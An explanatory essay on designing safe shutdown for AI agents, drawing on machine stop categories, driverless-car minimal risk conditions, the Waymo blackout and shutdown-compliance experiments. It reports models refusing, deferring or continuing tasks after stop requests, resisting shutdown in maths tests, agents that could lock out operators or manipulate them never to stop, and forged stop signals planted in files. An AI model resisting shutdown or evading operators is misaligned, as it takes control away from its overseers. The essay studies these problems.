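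Thorstad thinks a simpler kind of obedience may be enough. His dog wants to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. The dog prefers eating it unless Thorstad has asked it not to. In the same way, an agent could prefer to keep working until somebody asks it to stop. It would have a single set of preferences, in which the best action depends on whether anyone has made that request.

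Unlike Thornley, Thorstad doesn't forbid the agent from causing a stop request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage one. He also says the right shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances. But his argument concerns agents whose actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and hardly anyone would object to lesser damage, such as the beam going through the floor, if stopping the agent prevented that. For ordinary stops, designers would still have to list the circumstances and decide what the agent should do in each.

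## How are machines and AI agents stopped in practice?

Machine builders already work from lists of this kind. The international standard IEC 60204-1 sorts the ways of stopping a machine into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a table from a maker of robot arms, describes them roughly as follows:

- Category 0 removes the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the robot to rest in a controlled way and then removes the power.
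- Category 2 brings the robot to rest along its planned path and leaves the power on.

Engineers call category 0 an uncontrolled stop because nothing controls the machine's motion once the power is cut. A heavy grinding wheel may keep spinning for minutes. A category 1 stop leaves the power on so that the motor can brake the wheel first, which makes the machine harmless sooner.

According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, so someone who knows the machine makes it before anyone presses a button. *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, adds that categories 0 and 1 are allowed when there is danger, while category 2 is only for changing the machine's operating mode.

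The two manufacturers describe category 1 slightly differently. Universal Robots says the power goes off once the robot has stopped, while wenglor says it goes off after a delay, once the machine is in a safe state. The two conditions are probably equivalent for many robot arms, but not for a crane holding a beam above the second floor, because a motionless crane can still drop its load.

### The stop categories on the building site

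Suppose again that the crane's brake is worn, with a 60% chance of dropping the beam if the motor loses power.

| Stop | What the crane does | What happens to the beam |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Loses power at once | 60% chance that it falls |
| Category 1, where "safe" means motionless | Slows to a halt, then loses power | 60% chance that it falls |
| Category 1, where "safe" means load on the ground | Lowers the load for two minutes, then loses power | Reaches the ground |
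| Category 2 | Slows to a halt and keeps its power | Hangs from the motor |

A controlled stop helps here only if somebody has defined the safe state as "load on the ground", which the category itself doesn't do.

In a category 2 stop, the motor can hold the beam, which is much better than trusting the brake. But a crane with power can move again, which is presumably why category 2 is unsuitable when there is danger. People may also have sent the stop signal because they no longer trust the agent that runs the crane. A builder could avoid relying on the agent by giving the crane a small controller that the agent didn't write and can't override. When the signal comes, this controller takes over the motor, so the agent can be switched off while the beam is still in the air.

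The other machines need their own entries. An excavator on level ground can probably lose power safely in most positions, but the goods lift should first go to the nearest floor and open its doors. The pump should keep running until the concrete reaches the next planned joint in the slab. If there isn't one, somebody has to decide whether to pump for a few more minutes to avoid leaving the slab half poured.

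### Turning the list into an objective

A safe-state objective gives the agent credit for finishing in one of the end states that its designers have listed for the task:

U_S = E[v(e)]

Here e is the state of the site when the agent switches off, and v(e) is the value the designers gave it. Any unlisted state is worth 0. For the crane, a beam on the ground might be worth 10, and a beam in the air above empty floors 6. Suppose the agent expects to lower the beam successfully 98% of the time.

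- Lower the beam, then switch off: 0.98 × 10 = 9.8
- Clear the floors, then switch off: 0.4 × 6 = 2.4
- Switch off at once: 0

The utility function assigns no value to switching off at once, even if the brake holds, because its list of acceptable outcomes doesn't include a beam hanging over people. The agent therefore lowers the beam. If the crane's motor has burned out, the agent clears people from the floors below, as a careful foreman would.

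This avoids the main problem with the minimal-impact objective, which did not specify whether an intact floor or a smashed one should count as normal, because the designers have now decided that. The agent also has no reason to guard against a restart next week, since its score depends only on the state of the site when the agent switches off.

Like a restoration objective, though, the safe-state objective gives the agent a reason to lock people out until it has finished. If half of the 2% risk comes from the foreman pulling the plug in mid-lift, locking him out raises the score from 9.8 to 9.9. An ordinary factory machine doesn't have this problem, because its controller runs a fixed sequence and never compares plans. Designers could copy that as well, and have the agent call a stopping sequence that engineers have already tested. The agent would then have few decisions to make after the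 signal, which is probably an advantage.

### Where should a driverless car stop?

A robot arm usually stops where it works, but an automated car may have to stop anywhere, among bystanders. Engineers of automated cars have therefore had to define a safe end state, which they call a "minimal risk condition", for surroundings they can't fully predict.

The British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2020) gives two definitions. In January, the term meant a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision when the car can't complete its trip. By June, it meant a "stable, stopped condition" that a driver or driving system brings about to reduce the risk of a crash. The June definition is less demanding but easier to check. It would also suit a maximising agent better, since an agent following the January definition might keep driving in search of a slightly safer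 place to stop.

The engineering society SAE uses the term "minimal risk condition" to separate its levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car may need a human to bring it to this condition. At levels 4 and 5, the driving system has to do this itself, so a car's level depends on which stops count as a minimal risk condition. A proposal published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) argues that SAE's definition leaves this unclear. A car on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing has clearly reached a minimal risk condition, but it's debatable whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane has.

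The proposal would split the term in two:

- The attainable condition is the state that the driving system can reach given every constraint, including its own faults.
- The expected condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the car, with no allowance for its own faults.

If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be unable to reach the shoulder, so the system can and should stop in the lane. The same is true if a blizzard suddenly blocks a narrow road. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors that would show whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may be the best the system can do, but it was still expected to reach the shoulder and has failed to do so.

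Stanford CIS points out that the definition is circular without this distinction. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state a given system can reach, every system reaches it, and even a car that could only stop in its lane would count as level 4.

A safe-state objective can be circular in the same way. Suppose the designers tell the building-site agent to reach the safest state it can. An agent that never learned to lower a load could comply by leaving the beam in the air. So could an agent that had neglected the brake for a month, because it might no longer be able to lower the beam safely. Both agents would fail if they were judged against what a competent operator could have done with a well-maintained crane. This standard can't help an agent that has only bad options left when the signal comes, but designers could use it to test the agent before they let it run a crane.

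Stanford CIS concedes that it's hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins. For example, a brake actuator might belong to either, possibly depending on whether an ordinary car would have one too. It's similarly hard to say whether the software on the excavators is part of the agent, because the agent wrote it but it runs without the agent.

### The San Francisco power cut

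On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Some of the driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo pulled over with their hazard lights on, and others stopped where they were, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025).

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and says they had worked in smaller power cuts.

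SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its account of a hearing the following March that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also said that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

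ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on Waymo's data. One car can stop several times, so the number of separate cars that stalled is a little uncertain and may be below 1,500. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

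The power cut tested the idea that an agent in doubt can safely stop and wait for a person, though it didn't test a shutdown objective, because nobody had pressed a stop button. Stopping and waiting is sensible for one car at a quiet junction, where somebody can respond to the car quickly and few people need the space. In the power cut, the people who could respond were overwhelmed, and fire engines needed the road.

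Waymo later gave its fleet a more specific instruction. When officials urged residents to stay off the streets, the company paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park "appropriately" so it could return them to their depots in waves. Like a safe-state objective, this instruction gave the cars an end state to reach. Waymo says the instruction kept the cars from adding to the congestion or obstructing emergency vehicles at the peak of the recovery effort, although most of the harm had presumably happened by then.

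Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the jams show why the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, which he has been urging for four years. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3. Soon after the power cut, he suggested that the wireless network might have failed, leaving the cars unable to reach anyone, that the cars might have rejected remote workers' recommendations, or that Waymo might have lacked a good way to prioritize requests. Waymo's explanation, which Smith added as an update, supports the idea that requests had exceeded the company's capacity to answer them.

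Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking others. Somebody may have to move particular cars before others can go, and he thinks this is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. On the building site, the roller could park across the only ramp and keep the excavator behind it from reaching its own safe state, even if the designers chose a sensible end state for each machine.

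Waymo says it is giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of cars that wait for help, but the cars will also make more decisions that nobody has checked. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that a city supervisor wants legislation to fine companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations. A fine would make companies pay for some of the worst end states and leave them to work out how to avoid those states.

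International rules are also fairly open about where a car should stop. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which no longer suggests that the risk is as low as possible. Under this guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on and possibly its hazard lights flashing. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the system can do.

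Two months before the forum adopted the regulation, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, noted that the duty to report failures didn't cover a car that reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place. Under that wording, stopping in front of a fire station might have counted as a success.

### Why lists are harder to write for general agents

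European law calls for a safe end state in many other kinds of AI systems. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The Act doesn't define a safe state, which makes some sense for a law that covers so many uses. For software that sorts job applications, it might be a state in which the employer can still withdraw any rejection that applicants have received. Someone would have to define it separately for software that helps run a water supply.

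A crane's designers can write a good list because they know roughly what the crane will lift and how a lift can go wrong. An agent built on a general language model might move a company's database in the morning and bargain with a supplier in the afternoon. Its designers may not know about either job, let alone which one the agent will be doing when the stop signal comes.

Suppose such an agent has 20 jobs, each not begun, half done or finished. Together the jobs have 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible states, and nobody can choose an end state for each one. Designers could treat the jobs separately, much as engineers choose a stop category for each machine, which reduces the list to 60 entries. This works if the jobs don't affect each other. But suppose the agent has moved half of a customer database and has already told the customers to use the new address. Cancelling the move would normally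 be a safe way to stop, but here it would leave customers using an address that doesn't work.

Toolmakers could write part of the list. For example, a database tool could come with a rule that a stop either completes a transfer or cancels it and leaves the old copy in use. Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility ratings might help identify the tools that most need such a rule. But a toolmaker knows only what the tool does, not why the agent is using it. The maker of an email tool can ensure that no message is half sent when the agent stops, but can't know that the agent has promised the supplier an answer by five o'clock, or that the supplier will cancel the order if none arrives.

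Designers therefore need a fallback for situations that aren't on the list, and agents with more varied work will need it more often. A natural choice is for the agent to stop and ask a person, but a provider that stops thousands of agents at once may not have enough people to answer them.

### What a test of stopping can measure

Tests of language models mostly examine whether a model stops, not what state it leaves its work in. To build ShutdownMod, Biyani and colleagues took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted a stop request and noted how a model responded. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six versions of the request, for a total of 63,000 tests.

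Each shutdown request carried a digital signature. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown with the command DEFER, refuse it, or ask to have the signature checked before deciding. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to carry on with the task. They then had another model label the reasons given.

| Collection | Non-compliant responses | Of these, "nearly finished" | Of these, accepted the request but sent DEFER |
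|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.8% | 14.4% | 1.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| SWE-chat (recorded developer sessions) | 1.4% | 8.0% | 18.5% |

Most failures came from a few models. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are public, failed to comply in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench tests. Four of the seven models failed in at most 1.1% of tests on each of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and never failed on SWE-chat.

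In one "nearly finished" case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Under the suspend objective, this is a failure. Under a safe-state objective, whether it is a failure depends on why people sent the signal. They might be glad to have the repair submitted first if they needed the computer for something else, but they would want it left unsubmitted if they had lost confidence in the agent's repairs. An agent that planned to lower a beam before switching off would also have to choose DEFER, which the test would count as a failure.

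On SWE-bench, non-compliance was also more common when the stop request came later. It rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, where more responses claimed that the work was nearly finished. Some models treated a stop request as a deadline. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate, Kimi replied that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

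In almost a fifth of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model accepted the request and mentioned no unfinished work, but postponed anyway. These DEFER responses look more like confusion about the command than resistance. Even if all of them and the "nearly finished" responses were acceptable, the non-compliance rate on SWE-chat would only fall from 1.4% to about 1%.

Many of the other failures are harder to excuse. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmation that the request was genuine. On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, most non-compliant models issued more commands for the task rather than postponing or refusing.

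ShutdownMod provides useful evidence about whether models obey a stop request that has arrived, but it can't measure the state an agent leaves behind. The test software blocked the models' task commands, and a decision to stop didn't switch off any live process. A model that stopped with a database half moved would get the same result as one that stopped with nothing under way. The tests therefore can't show which shutdown objective is best. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent could score perfectly by manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop.

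The models may have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested. Two other models rated how much the transcripts looked like evaluations, from 0 to 1. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts each averaged above 0.94. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.788, close to the 0.807 for real use, so the SWE-chat results are probably a better guide to how models behave in real use.

### Forged stop signals

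Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests in which the model could not verify a stop request. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply 47.5% of the time and Fable 5 failed 23.0% of the time, though Fable 5 always complied when it could verify the request. The researchers also planted stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. The agent should keep going in these cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one, and Qwen in none.

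The risk of forged stop signals is a reason to prefer a stop that ends in a safe state, even for an agent that everyone trusts. If a forged signal makes the agent cut the crane's power, the beam may go through the floor, whereas if the agent lowers the beam and parks the machines, the site loses some working time. A safer end state limits the harm a forged signal can do and gives people less reason to hesitate before sending a real one.

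### Telling a model how to stop

An experiment at Palisade Research suggests that the content of the instruction also matters. As Thorstad reports, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that their next request for a problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

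Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its current task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025) told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which in this set-up meant to keep asking for the next problem. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad takes this as a sign that people should make shutdown requests clear and explain them, but thinks one study of one task can't support much more.

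The follow-up also suggests that it can help to say what stopping involves, instead of only insisting that it matters. Stop categories do this for machines by describing what each machine should do. But in the maths test, a single command was enough to stop properly, and stopping early only left some problems unsolved. An agent halfway through moving a database would also need instructions on which copy to keep, whom to tell that the move has stopped, and what to do if nobody answers.
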